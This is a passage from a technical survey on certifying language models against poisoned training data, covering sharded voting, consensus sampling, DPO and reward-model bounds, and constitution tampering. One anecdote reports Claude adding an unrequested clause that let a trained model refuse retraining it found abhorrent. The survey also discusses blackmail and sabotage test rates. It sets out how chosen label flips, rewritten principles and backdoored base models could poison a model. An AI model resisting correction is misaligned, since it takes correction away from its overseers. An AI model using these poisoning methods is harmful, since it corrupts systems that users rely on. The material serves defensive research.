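A guarantee for a few tokens is still useful because, as *ShallowDefend* (2026) recounts, ordinary safety training changes little in a base model's responses beyond the first few tokens. If poisoning cannot change an opening such as "I can't help with that", the rest of the response will often be a refusal too. But the certificate does not guarantee this, because an attacker could train the model to refuse in the first sentence and comply in the second.

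Some training methods affect more of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares how likely trained and untrained models are to continue an unsafe response. Between tokens 20 and 100, the standard method made each unsafe token about 27 times less likely on average, and a staged method about 8,000 times less likely. Stronger resistance at these positions might produce more decisive votes and longer validity horizons, but these experiments did not involve voting.

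### Harmful phrases and their paraphrases

A validity certificate covers only the harmful phrases that the defender lists. Even if poisoning cannot make the model produce "mix bleach with ammonia", the model might still produce "combine ammonia and bleach", or the original phrase after a friendly opening sentence. Each variation needs its own certificate. Similarly, *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) defines a limit on the probability of every unwanted response to any prompt, but establishes it using a finite set of examples.

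Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid listing harmful outputs. Their algorithm combines k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, a randomly chosen model writes a response. The algorithm accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k. Responses that only a few models would write rarely pass. If no response passes within R rounds, the system abstains. For any set of unsafe responses, Kalai and colleagues prove that

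chance of an unsafe response ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

The set can include every possible paraphrase, because the algorithm never needs to know what is in it.

This guarantee could be combined with sharding. If 20 models learn from separate shards, five changes can corrupt at most five of them. Suppose the other 15 respond unsafely to a certain prompt once in 10,000 attempts on average. With R = 10, the combined system would respond unsafely at most once in 1,000 attempts. The developer would still have to estimate the clean models' rate of unsafe responses without knowing which models were clean.

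The main drawback is that the system may often abstain. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little in what they write. If two models overlap by 90% at every token, their overlap over a 50-token response could be as low as 0.5%. With R = 10, the system would then abstain about 95% of the time.

Neither method protects against poisoned pretraining if every copy begins from the same model, as all 20 did in the HH-RLHF experiment.

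### Making the vote cheaper

With 500 GPUs running in parallel, a tool call could take 0.3 seconds again, but the system would still have to run all 500 models. Fine-tuning only the last three layers reduces the computation because the first 13 layers are then the same in every copy and need to run only once. The system runs 13 + 3 × 500 = 1,513 layers instead of 8,000, roughly a fifth as many, and Ghitu and Wicker measured a speed-up of up to 5.9 times.

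LoRA also makes it practical to keep many copies in memory. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes systems that store one base model and a small adapter for each task, and process requests for different adapters together. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that such systems typically hold thousands of adapters, but slow down when small and large adapters are mixed. Voting copies would have adapters of equal size, so they should avoid this slowdown.

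*LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves more computation by dropping the adapter partway through a response and generating the rest with the base model alone. It handled up to three times as many requests as vLLM, a widely used serving system, with an average relative loss of 2.89% in accuracy.

The same idea could in principle extend a short certificate to a whole response. If the copies voted on the first eight tokens and a trusted base model wrote the rest, an attack that could not change those eight tokens could not change the later ones either. The switch would have to come at a fixed point, because otherwise an attacker might influence when it happened. The base model would also have to continue a refusal safely without its adapter, and its ability to do so would need testing.

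Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, replace the group with a single model after training. They fine-tune a "teacher" on each supplier's dataset, have the teachers jointly write new responses to the training prompts, and train a "student" on those responses. Under one rule, each token's score is the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, so one poisoned teacher cannot raise the score alone. Another rule changes the base model's prediction only when all the teachers would move it in the same direction.

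They tested the second rule on a 7-billion-parameter model, with four teachers that had all learned to classify users' requests. Between one and three of the teachers had also learned to give bad medical advice. The students gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5% of their medical answers and classified requests about as accurately as the teachers, but no certificate guarantees these results.

A stability certificate could still hold after this process if it covered every response the teachers wrote for the student. An attack within the budget would then leave the student's training data unchanged, and deterministic training would produce the same student. The prompts would have to be trusted, and every token of every response would need a large enough radius. Current stability horizons of six to eight tokens are far too short.

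### Bounding a single preference-trained model

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) bounds the effect of flipped labels on a single DPO training run, so it needs no vote. Flipping a pair's label shifts its gradient by a fixed amount, which the developer can calculate before training. The method removes the K pairs with the largest possible shifts, then limits how far K flipped labels could move the model's parameters. The proof applies to log-linear models, which score each response with a weighted sum of fixed features. It does not cover full fine-tuning of a language model, which also changes the features.

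The bound can be very loose even for log-linear models. Suppose an attacker can flip the labels of ten out of 1,000 preference pairs, and the model has 100 features. The two responses in each pair are a distance of 1 apart in feature space, and β, which controls how closely DPO keeps the model to its starting point, is 0.1. After long training, the closed-form bound allows the log-odds between two responses to shift by at least 120. A shift of five is enough to cut a 90% preference for refusing to 6%.

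Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and propose a penalty that keeps the parameters small. The penalty tightens the bound but moves the model further from ordinary DPO on clean data. A developer would still have to work out whether the remaining shift could change the words of a refusal.

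## Can a reward model be certified, and does the guarantee reach the model trained on it?

Researchers have certified only very simple reward models, and no published certificate extends to a language model trained on a reward model's scores. Poisoned preference data changes the reward model, which then changes the language model that people use. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model, so Ghitu and Wicker's certificates and the bound from Yang and colleagues apply directly to the trained model.

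### From preferences to scores to behaviour

A reward model gives a score r(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater's choice between two responses depends only on the gap between their scores:

chance of preferring A to B = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training makes the recorded choices as likely as possible by minimising the average of

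−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the response the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected. Flipping a label swaps the two.

The scores then train the language model, which researchers call the policy. In a common method described by Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy writes several responses to each prompt. Training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to its starting point, π_ref. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, use a standard formula for the policy that best balances the scores against the penalty:

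π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Small changes in a score can have large effects. With β = 0.1, raising one response's score by 0.5 makes it 148 times as likely relative to the others.

### An attacker who adapts during training

Most poisoning certificates assume that the attacker tampers with the dataset once, before training. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who watches the model learn and chooses each poisoned example in response. Users of a chatbot could do this if its developer kept retraining it on their feedback.

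In this setting, the learner receives one example z at a time and updates its parameters θ. With probability ε, the example comes from the attacker, who knows θ. The new parameters depend only on the old ones and the latest example, so learning is a Markov process. The attacker tries to maximize the long-run average loss.

Finding the best attack is a linear program. Its variables describe how often the learner is at each value of θ and what the attacker does there. The constraints require these frequencies to stay the same after one more update. Because θ can take infinitely many values, the program is usually too large to solve directly, but a dual solution gives an upper bound. For any function g,

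average loss ≤ maximum over θ and z of [loss(θ) + expected g(θ′) − g(θ)]

where z is the attacker's example and θ′ the parameters after the update. The function g(θ) can be thought of as the damage stored up in θ. Its rises and falls cancel out over a long run, so the average of the bracket equals the average loss, and an average cannot exceed the maximum.

Suppose θ is a single number, every clean example is 1, and the attacker supplies 10% of the examples and can choose any value from −1 to 1. Each update moves θ a tenth of the way towards the new example, and the loss is 1 − θ. With g(θ) = 10(1 − θ), the bracket simplifies to 1 minus the average example, whatever θ is. The attacker can lower the average example to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the certified loss is 0.2. An attacker who always sends −1 achieves exactly this loss. A poor choice of g still gives a valid bound, but a looser one, such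 as 2 when g = 0.

Bose and colleagues applied the method to HelpSteer, a public dataset of responses that people rated from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They passed each prompt and response through BERT, an older language model, with its parameters frozen, and reduced its output to 30 features. The reward was a weighted sum of these features plus a constant. The certificates showed that some training settings left this reward model much more vulnerable than others, so a developer could compare certificates to choose settings.

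This model had 31 trained parameters, while recent experiments train reward models with millions or billions. It learned from ratings of single responses, not from pairs, and used a hinge loss instead of the Bradley–Terry loss. The certificate limits only the average loss, so an attacker may be able to choose which responses the model gets wrong. Since the hinge loss is at least 1 whenever the reward has the wrong sign, a certified loss of 0.2 means that at most 20% of responses get the wrong sign on average. The calculation also needs a sample of clean data, which voting-based certificates do not need.

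### Theorems that assume more about the data

Other guarantees cover preference pairs but depend on assumptions that a developer cannot fully check. Bukharin and colleagues assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model except on a few pairs, where the score gap is shifted by an unknown but limited amount. Their method, R3M, estimates each pair's shift along with the rewards and penalises shifts so that most are zero. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the gradient from any single pair is limited to a tenth of its usual maximum, however strongly the pair's label contradicts the other data.

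Their theorem covers a finite table of prompts and responses. If s of the n pairs are corrupted, the squared error in the reward is at most proportional to

(s + number of prompt–response combinations) / n

With enough data, R3M recovers the true score gaps as long as the share of corrupted pairs shrinks toward zero. If an attacker controls a fixed 3%, more data does not remove the error. The theorem sets the penalty weight at 1/n, which makes the best estimate of every shift zero. The theorem therefore describes ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting with bounded rewards and does not show that R3M improves on it. The error is also averaged over the pairs in the dataset, so the result may be useful to a developer with a few careless raters but does not cover responses unlike those in the dataset.

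Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove a guarantee that extends to the policy. The attacker may rewrite a share ε of the preference pairs, including the responses. Their method fits the reward while leaving out the share ε of pairs that the reward explains worst. It then finds the range of rewards consistent with the data and looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that range.

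The theorem limits how far this policy's average performance can fall below that of a chosen comparison policy. It assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features. If the data are informative about every feature, the limit is roughly proportional to ε. Under weaker assumptions, it grows with √ε or even the fourth root of ε, in which case halving the limit could require reducing corruption to a sixteenth. The limit also includes a factor of at least the square of the number of steps, which is 10,000 if each token of a 100-token response counts as a step. The result is most relevant to someone training a simple policy on a fixed dataset with broad coverage.

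Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, published in September, study a learner that collects one new comparison in each of K rounds. An attacker sees each label and may flip up to C of them. The learner must know C, or an upper limit on it, in advance. Their bound concerns regret, the total performance lost over all rounds compared with the best policy. Performance here means the average reward in the worst share α of cases, which suits safety better than an overall average. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the bound is

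(d/κ) × √(K/α) + dC/(κα)

where d is the number of features and κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score gaps into choices. The second term is the cost of the attack, and it grows in proportion to the number of flips. With 30 features, κ = 0.2 and α = 0.1, each flip adds 1,500 to the bound. Over a million rounds, 100 flips would add 0.15 per round. This could reassure a developer who collects feedback indefinitely, but not one who trains once on a few thousand pairs.

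### Random swaps and chosen swaps

Random label errors do surprisingly little visible damage in experiments with larger reward models. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Wu measured the reward margin, the average score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, on 8,552 unaltered test pairs.

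Halving the margin required swapping 16.3% of the labels (about 26,000 pairs) for the smaller model and 32.6% (about 52,000 pairs) for the larger one. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy, the share of test pairs that a model ranks correctly, by only 0.9 percentage points, although the model's preference changed on 11% of the test pairs.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains why the two measures diverge. Suppose 90% of raters would prefer one response to another, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. If 16.3% of labels are swapped at random, that response is labelled as preferred in only 77% of comparisons, and the gap falls to 1.2. It still has the higher score, as it would with any share of random swaps below half.

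A smaller margin still matters when the scores are used to choose between responses. Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used the corrupted reward models to pick the best, and judged the picks with a model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of choosing this way shrank as corruption rose, and disappeared at 50%. Even at 50%, the corrupted models' own scores kept rising with the number of responses to choose from, so a developer who watched those scores would have seen steady improvement.

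Asking raters to confirm their choices may not expose tampering either. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared pairs of responses and then explained their choices, but on some trials the page swapped in the response they had rejected. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps.

A real attacker would choose which labels to flip. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the reward signal almost disappeared, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. An attacker with a narrower aim may need far fewer flips. *SAFER* (2025) cites attacks that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of preference labels, or about 480 pairs in a dataset the size of HH-RLHF. If those pairs included every example about one dangerous topic, the reward could reverse on that topic while the average margin and accuracy hardly changed.

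In log-linear DPO, flipping a label causes a fixed gradient shift, which makes flips easy to bound but also helps an attacker. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows that flips also cause a fixed shift in a reward model that takes a weighted sum of features. Random flips slightly weaken everything the model learns from the data, but an attacker can select flips whose shifts add up in one direction. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, but the paper gives two practical search methods. A certificate has to cover the attacker's best possible selection, so Wu's figures of 16% and 33% cannot serve as certified radii.

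### Why the policy finds the reward's errors

Even a certificate covering most of the reward model's scores would not protect the policy, because the policy learns to write whatever scores highest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward can be accurate on average over the observed comparisons and still lead to a much worse policy. Training pushes the policy toward responses whose scores are too high, including ones that were rare or absent in the preference data.

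*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible responses to one prompt. Before training, the first two each have a probability of 49%, and the third has 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward gives 60% weight to quality and 40% to a spurious feature. If only the third response has this feature, with a value of 1, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst response scores highest. The table applies the policy formula to these scores.

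| Strength of penalty (β) | Probability of the worst response | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.47 |

Training on this reward improves the policy at first but ruins it if continued too far. Yet the reward would correctly rank 92% of pairs of different responses drawn from the original model. A poisoning attack could exploit the same weakness by raising the score of one rare response, and a certificate for the comparison between the first two responses would remain true throughout.

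Ono and colleagues provide part of the missing link. They calculate how far the reward model's final layer would have to change before training pushed a given response in the opposite direction. If that layer is a weighted sum of features, the distance is

(gap between the response's score and the group average) / (distance between its features and the group's average features)

If the score gap is 0.3 and the feature distance is 1.5, the radius is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2, so no weight change of length less than 0.2 can turn encouragement into discouragement. A training method that gives less weight to responses with small radii reduced the exploitation of reward errors in tests.

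To use this radius as a poisoning certificate, which it was not designed to be, a developer would also need to prove how far poisoning could move the weights. Even then, the guarantee would cover only a single update. If one response in the first batch changed direction, the policy would generate different responses in the next, and the radii computed for the original responses would no longer apply.

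### What an end-to-end certificate would need

One solution is to bound the change in the score of every possible response. If no score for a prompt can change by more than s, the policy formula implies that the probability of any set of responses, such as all the harmful ones, can rise by at most a factor of

e^(2s/β)

The developer does not need to list the harmful responses.

A linear reward model allows a simple calculation of s, although nobody appears to have published it as a certificate. Suppose each response's features have a length of at most 1, and the developer minimises the total Bradley–Terry loss plus (λ/2) times the squared length of the weights. Each flipped label shifts the gradient by at most 2, so m flips can move the weights, and therefore any score, by at most 2m/λ. The probability of a harmful response can then rise by at most a factor of

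e^(4m / (λβ))

With λ = 200 and β = 0.1, ten flips can make harmful responses at most 7.4 times as likely. A probability of one in a million would then stay below one in 100,000. Fifty flips could raise it to about 2%, and with 100 flips the bound no longer limits it. The calculation assumes trusted features and a policy that matches the formula exactly, which real training only approximates. A larger λ strengthens the guarantee but shrinks the scores, so the policy learns less from them.

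*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) proves lower bounds, for linear rewards, on how many preference pairs an attacker must add to force the policy close to a chosen target. These bounds cover both stages of training, but only for that target. An attacker who would accept any policy that complies with one dangerous request might need fewer pairs.

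Another possibility is to train, say, 20 reward models on separate shards, have them vote on which of two responses is better, and train a single policy on the results. If an attack cannot change any vote in the first batch, the first update stays the same. With fixed random seeds, the policy then generates the same responses for the second batch, and the same argument applies to each later batch. The guarantee therefore requires every vote in the run to withstand the attack. If 0.01% of 100,000 votes were too close, ten could change. Skipping close votes would not help, because an attacker could push a vote across whatever threshold the developer set.

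Voting also does not correct mistakes that the reward models share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that models trained with different seeds can still make the same errors on the outputs that optimisation leads to.

Having policies vote avoids the need to certify each score. *COPA* (2022) did this for reinforcement learning from fixed datasets by training a separate policy on each shard of the data and combining the policies' decisions. For a language model, the developer would train a reward model and a policy on each shard, then have the policies vote on each token, as Ghitu and Wicker's models do. A poisoned shard could ruin the reward model and policy trained on it, but it would still change only one vote.

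This would require a full reinforcement learning run for every shard, and the usual limit on the radius would still apply. Covering 480 chosen flips in HH-RLHF would take at least 960 shards, with about 167 pairs in each. The policies would have to agree almost unanimously, even though each learned from a reward model trained on so few comparisons.

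## Can a constitution be certified?

Nobody appears to have published a certificate for a constitution. The nearest result is Ghitu and Wicker's certificate for text learned from preference data, which counts changed preference pairs rather than changed principles. A developer could adapt existing voting methods, but they work only if several independent principles or examples support the same answer.

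Developers use constitutions in three ways, and tampering means something different in each.

| Use of the constitution | One example | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | One principle | The wording of a principle, or the list itself |
| Guide for generating or judging training data | One piece of training text | Finished examples, or a principle that shapes many of them |
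| Principles extracted from preference data | One preference pair | Labels or whole pairs |

### Principles in the prompt

The simplest way to use a constitution is to put it in the prompt ahead of each request. The model's parameters don't change, but a certificate could still prove that rewriting one principle would not change the answer. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (2024) raises a similar concern about the worked examples that people put in prompts to teach a model a task. No published certificate appears to cover either case.

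The closest certified methods protect retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate the retrieved passages into groups, have the model answer from each group alone, and combine the answers. For multiple-choice answers, a vote is enough. For free text, their method extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those whose count reaches a threshold. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords.

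Suppose the threshold is three and the attacker controls one passage, which forms its own group. A keyword is always kept if it appears in at least three clean answers and always dropped if it appears in fewer than two, so the attacker can affect only keywords that appear in exactly two. The certification procedure generates the final answer for every combination of those keywords and reports the worst result. On a set of questions about current events, Xiang and colleagues report 71% accuracy without an attack and 38% certified accuracy with one corrupted passage out of ten.

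The method could protect worked examples in a prompt, because every example helps to teach the same distinction. If a prompt contains 20 requests labelled "refuse" or "comply", the developer could split them into ten pairs, run the model once with each pair, and take the majority answer. Replacing five examples could change at most five of the ten votes, so a unanimous answer would survive if ties went to it.

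A constitution is a worse fit. Xiang and colleagues point out that a robust answer is possible only when useful clean passages outnumber malicious ones. Many web pages give the height of Everest, but a constitution may mention chemical weapons only once. Xiang and colleagues also assume the attacker can change only the passages, not the instruction in the prompt, but here the attacker changes the instruction.

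A later method, *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If at most a fifth of the documents are corrupt and the contradiction detector's error rates are low enough, the chance of keeping a corrupt one shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. But genuine principles often conflict. A rule to answer medical questions and an exception for lethal doses would give contradictory answers to some requests, and the filter might discard the exception.

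*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far poisoned passages can move a numerical representation of the retrieved text. Like a bound on a steering vector, this bound does not establish what the model will write. The paper also excludes passages that contain hidden instructions, and a constitution consists almost entirely of instructions.

### Splitting at the source

In the second use, a model reads the constitution while it writes or grades training examples. Suppose a constitution has 30 principles and a model writes 80 examples from each, making 2,400. If the developer splits these at random into ten shards, a unanimous vote can survive changes to up to five examples. That protects against someone who tampers with the examples after the model has written them.

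The certificate gives no protection against someone who rewrites a principle before the model writes the examples. Rewriting one principle changes 80 examples, about eight in each shard, and the chance that at least one shard contains none of them is about 0.2%. If the model reads the whole constitution each time it writes an example, the rewritten principle can affect all 2,400 examples.

The developer therefore has to split the principles before generating anything. Principles 1 to 3 go to the first group, 4 to 6 to the second, and so on. A model writes 240 examples from each group without seeing the other principles, and the developer trains a separate model on each set. Rewriting a principle can then change only one of the ten votes, provided the random seeds are fixed and no later filter compares examples across groups.

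The table gives the result for three requests, with ties going to refusal.

| Request | Refuse | Comply | Answer | Rewritten principles it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every group's principles discourage it | 10 | 0 | Refuse | 5 |
| Most groups' principles discourage it | 8 | 2 | Refuse | 3 |
| Only one principle forbids it | 1 | 9 | Comply | 3 |

In the last row, nine models never learned the relevant rule, so the certificate protects the wrong answer. Copying each principle into several groups would teach the rule to more models, but one rewritten principle would then change several votes. With two copies, a unanimous vote survives two rewrites instead of five. If the right answer depends on a single principle, no method can guarantee that answer after an attacker reverses the principle. Either the model learned the answer from that principle, and would learn the opposite from the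 reversed one, or it had already learned the answer elsewhere.

Splitting also breaks the connections between principles. A rule that safety takes priority over helpfulness is of little use to a model trained on no principles about either. The developer could keep related principles together, but if most refer to one another, there may be only two or three groups, and a vote among three models can withstand at most one change. The problem is worse for Claude's constitution, which is not a list. Askell and colleagues describe it as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude and aim to keep all other guidance and training consistent with it, so a change to it could affect every later dataset.

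Splitting by author, as with contributors to a fine-tuning set, is more promising. Ten teams could each write a complete constitution, and the developer could train one model on each. The result of a unanimous vote would then withstand five dishonest teams, even if they had rewritten every sentence of their documents. Narang and colleagues have this kind of attacker in mind when they object to budgets that count examples. Their method assumes that more sources teach the desired behaviour than any one unwanted behaviour. A majority vote also requires the desired answer to win on each request. Teams would probably agree about bomb-making instructions but disagree about medical advice, so the guarantee would be weakest on contested questions.

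Even ten honest teams would not help if one faulty model wrote all the training text. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare documents that would teach another model to accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude's instructions included an exception he had not requested, which allowed a model to refuse changes it found abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many of the documents it was trained on. This is one person's account of one experiment, which he calls highly anecdotal, but it illustrates how a single clause in the instructions can affect a whole dataset.

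Certifying only the final fine-tuning data would not be enough either. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of their values, then fine-tuned the models. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents described different specifications.

### How far a few principles generalise

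Whether split models would vote sensibly depends on how much a model can learn from part of a constitution. The best evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026), which covers the chats in which Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas. To produce these chats, Anthropic divided the constitution into sections and generated scenarios from them. A model drafted each response, then rewrote it with the relevant section in view.

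That rewriting step had by far the largest effect. The researchers tested whether the trained model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime in fictional scenarios. It misbehaved about 1% of the time with the rewriting step and 19% of the time without it. An attacker who altered the constitution at this step would therefore tamper with the most influential part of the process.

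Examples closer to the test were less effective. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding explicit ethical reasoning to such examples worked much better, but it took about 85 million tokens of them to match 3 million tokens of the advice chats. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. These gains lasted through later reinforcement learning.

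Kutasov and colleagues expected the documents to work partly because a model with a detailed picture of Claude's character might acquire all of that character from training on a few traits. This offers some hope for splitting, since a model trained on three principles might behave well on matters covered by the other 27. But their models saw documents about the whole constitution, and a split model would not. If models do generalise this broadly, an altered principle could also change a model's behaviour well outside that principle's subject.

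Anthropic's interpretability team was more cautious in December. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who measured a limited set of scenarios, mostly on older and smaller Claude models. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests the models had not fully adopted the intended character. A direct test would be to train ten models on separate parts of a constitution and count how often they agree, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

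### Principles extracted from preference data

The third use starts with preference pairs and works backwards to the principles that would explain them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do this in five steps:

1. A language model looks at one labelled pair at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
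2. A clustering method groups similar principles.
3. The algorithm picks one principle at random from each cluster.
4. A language model judges which response each principle favours in every pair, or whether the principle is irrelevant.
5. The algorithm discards principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs or don't help to reproduce the labels. It ranks the rest by correct judgments minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

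The method needs little data, which makes it easy to poison. In one experiment, Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in a training set of 65 pairs. On unseen pairs with reversed labels, GPT-4o matched 66% of the labels with the extracted constitution and 27% without it. The experiment was designed to test flexibility, not to simulate an attack, but it shows that the method can turn bad labels into a readable set of bad principles.

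A few poisoned pairs could also add a new principle. Henneking and Beger (2025) found in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* that the first step often produces principles that fit only one conversation, such as one about a user's interest in a particular hot sauce. The 10% rule should remove these, but in a set of 65 pairs, seven poisoned pairs are enough to satisfy it.

The last step is easy to certify if the candidate principles come from a trusted list. Changing one pair can lower one principle's score by two and raise another's by two, so *m* changes can narrow the gap between them by at most 4*m*. If a selected principle scores 30 and the best rejected one scores 10, four changes cannot remove the selected principle, provided it still meets the other cut-offs. Principles just above the cut-off have almost no protection. The guarantee does not cover the full method, because a poisoned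 pair can introduce a new candidate and alter the clusters.

Voting can cover the full method. The largest set that Findeis and colleagues used has 648 pairs, which would split into nine shards of 72. The developer would extract a constitution from each shard, have a fixed language model judge new responses with each constitution, and take the majority decision. If the vote were unanimous, up to four changes to the preference data could not alter the decision. Even a poisoned pair containing hidden instructions for the extracting model could corrupt only its own shard's constitution.

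Voting on the principles themselves would produce a single constitution, but someone would have to decide when two differently worded principles mean the same thing. A trusted list of candidate principles avoids this, since each shard can vote on whether to include each one. With nine shards, if every included principle has at least seven votes and every excluded one has at most two, no two changes can alter the constitution. Training data generated deterministically from it would also stay the same. Extraction is the easiest of the three uses to certify because many preference pairs can support the same principle.

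### The same principles, read differently

Even a certified list of principles does not determine a model's decisions. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of applying the same extracted principles to pairs of responses. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose the better response. In the other, it judged the pair by each principle separately and went with the majority. Averaged over three datasets and six models, the two methods agreed only 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Filtering and rewriting the principles raised agreement to 78%.

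Different models also apply the same principle differently. When two models both judged a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured 72% to 73% of the time. A single model judging the same principle twice gave the same answer 80.5% of the time, so some of the disagreement between models is noise. The rest comes from how each model interprets the words. Clifford and colleagues conclude that developers should evaluate a constitution together with the model and rule used to apply it.

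A certificate for the nine-shard vote requires the same model to read every constitution, with the model and random seeds fixed in advance. Upgrading the model would require computing the certificates again. The choice of model can matter a great deal. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance when Findeis and colleagues gave it the constitutions that GPT-4o had extracted from the reversed labels.

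## What can go wrong while a certificate holds?

A model can give a dangerous answer while its certificate holds, because the certificate guarantees only that tampering with up to a set number of training examples, called the radius, would not change the answer. The answer may have been wrong without any tampering, or the cause may be the prompt, the starting model or a contributor who supplied more examples than the radius covers.

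### Wrong answers and missing situations

Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling system chose the wrong tool on about a third of requests, although its median radius was close to the maximum. If all 500 copies make the same mistake, the vote is unanimous and the mistake gets the largest possible radius.

Data that nobody has poisoned can also teach such mistakes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied two datasets of human judgments and found that people often gave inconsistent answers. Leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's view of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The two versions of the labels contradict each other on those prompts, so at least one must be wrong, but a model trained on either could have a large certified radius there.

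The training data may also omit a situation the model will face in use. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 chat examples and then connects it to a company's email. None of the examples involves a request to forward a colleague's private messages. If ten models trained on separate shards all comply with such a request, the certificate guarantees that the ensemble would still comply after five changes to the data. The developer would need to add examples of such requests, since a larger certified radius would not correct the behaviour.

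### Prompts and starting models

A certificate for one prompt does not cover an altered version of it, such as the same request placed in a role-play story. Rose and Oprea's joint certificates cover changes to the test input, but only within a fixed distance of the original.

The starting model may also contain a backdoor. If all the voting copies begin from that model, they might all comply when a prompt contains the trigger, even if every fine-tuning example is clean. The certificate would then guarantee only that a limited number of poisoned fine-tuning examples could not change the vote to comply.

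A certificate that covers changes to only a limited number of examples does not protect against small edits to every example. A certificate for a reward model does not extend to the policy trained on that model's scores.

### Counting sources instead of examples

A single contributor can easily change more examples than a certified radius covers. With 20 shards, a certificate can cover at most ten changes. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) describes a preference dataset in which each person answered about 180 questions on average.

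The remedy, as suggested for contributors to a fine-tuning set, is to keep each source's data in one shard so that the source controls only one vote. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves this guarantee for federated learning. It assigns participants to groups by hashing their user IDs and trains one model per group. Its radius formula is the same as that of Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), but counts participants instead of examples.

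One test divided the MNIST digits among 1,000 participants and trained 500 models. Certified accuracy was 81% with 100 malicious participants, who would together hold about 6,000 images. By comparison, DPA's median radius on MNIST was 509 changes, even with 3,000 shards.

Suppose five annotators each write 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples. If the developer hashes the examples into ten shards, a unanimous vote survives at most five changes, but one dishonest annotator could poison every shard. The table shows what happens if each annotator's examples go into a separate shard.

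| Vote among the five models | Dishonest annotators the answer survives | Examples those annotators could poison |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 2 | 400 |
| 4 to 1 | 1 | 200 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 0 |

Grouping examples by annotator weakens protection against scattered tampering. An intruder who altered one example from each of three annotators could control three of the five votes, so a unanimous vote can withstand only two scattered changes instead of five.

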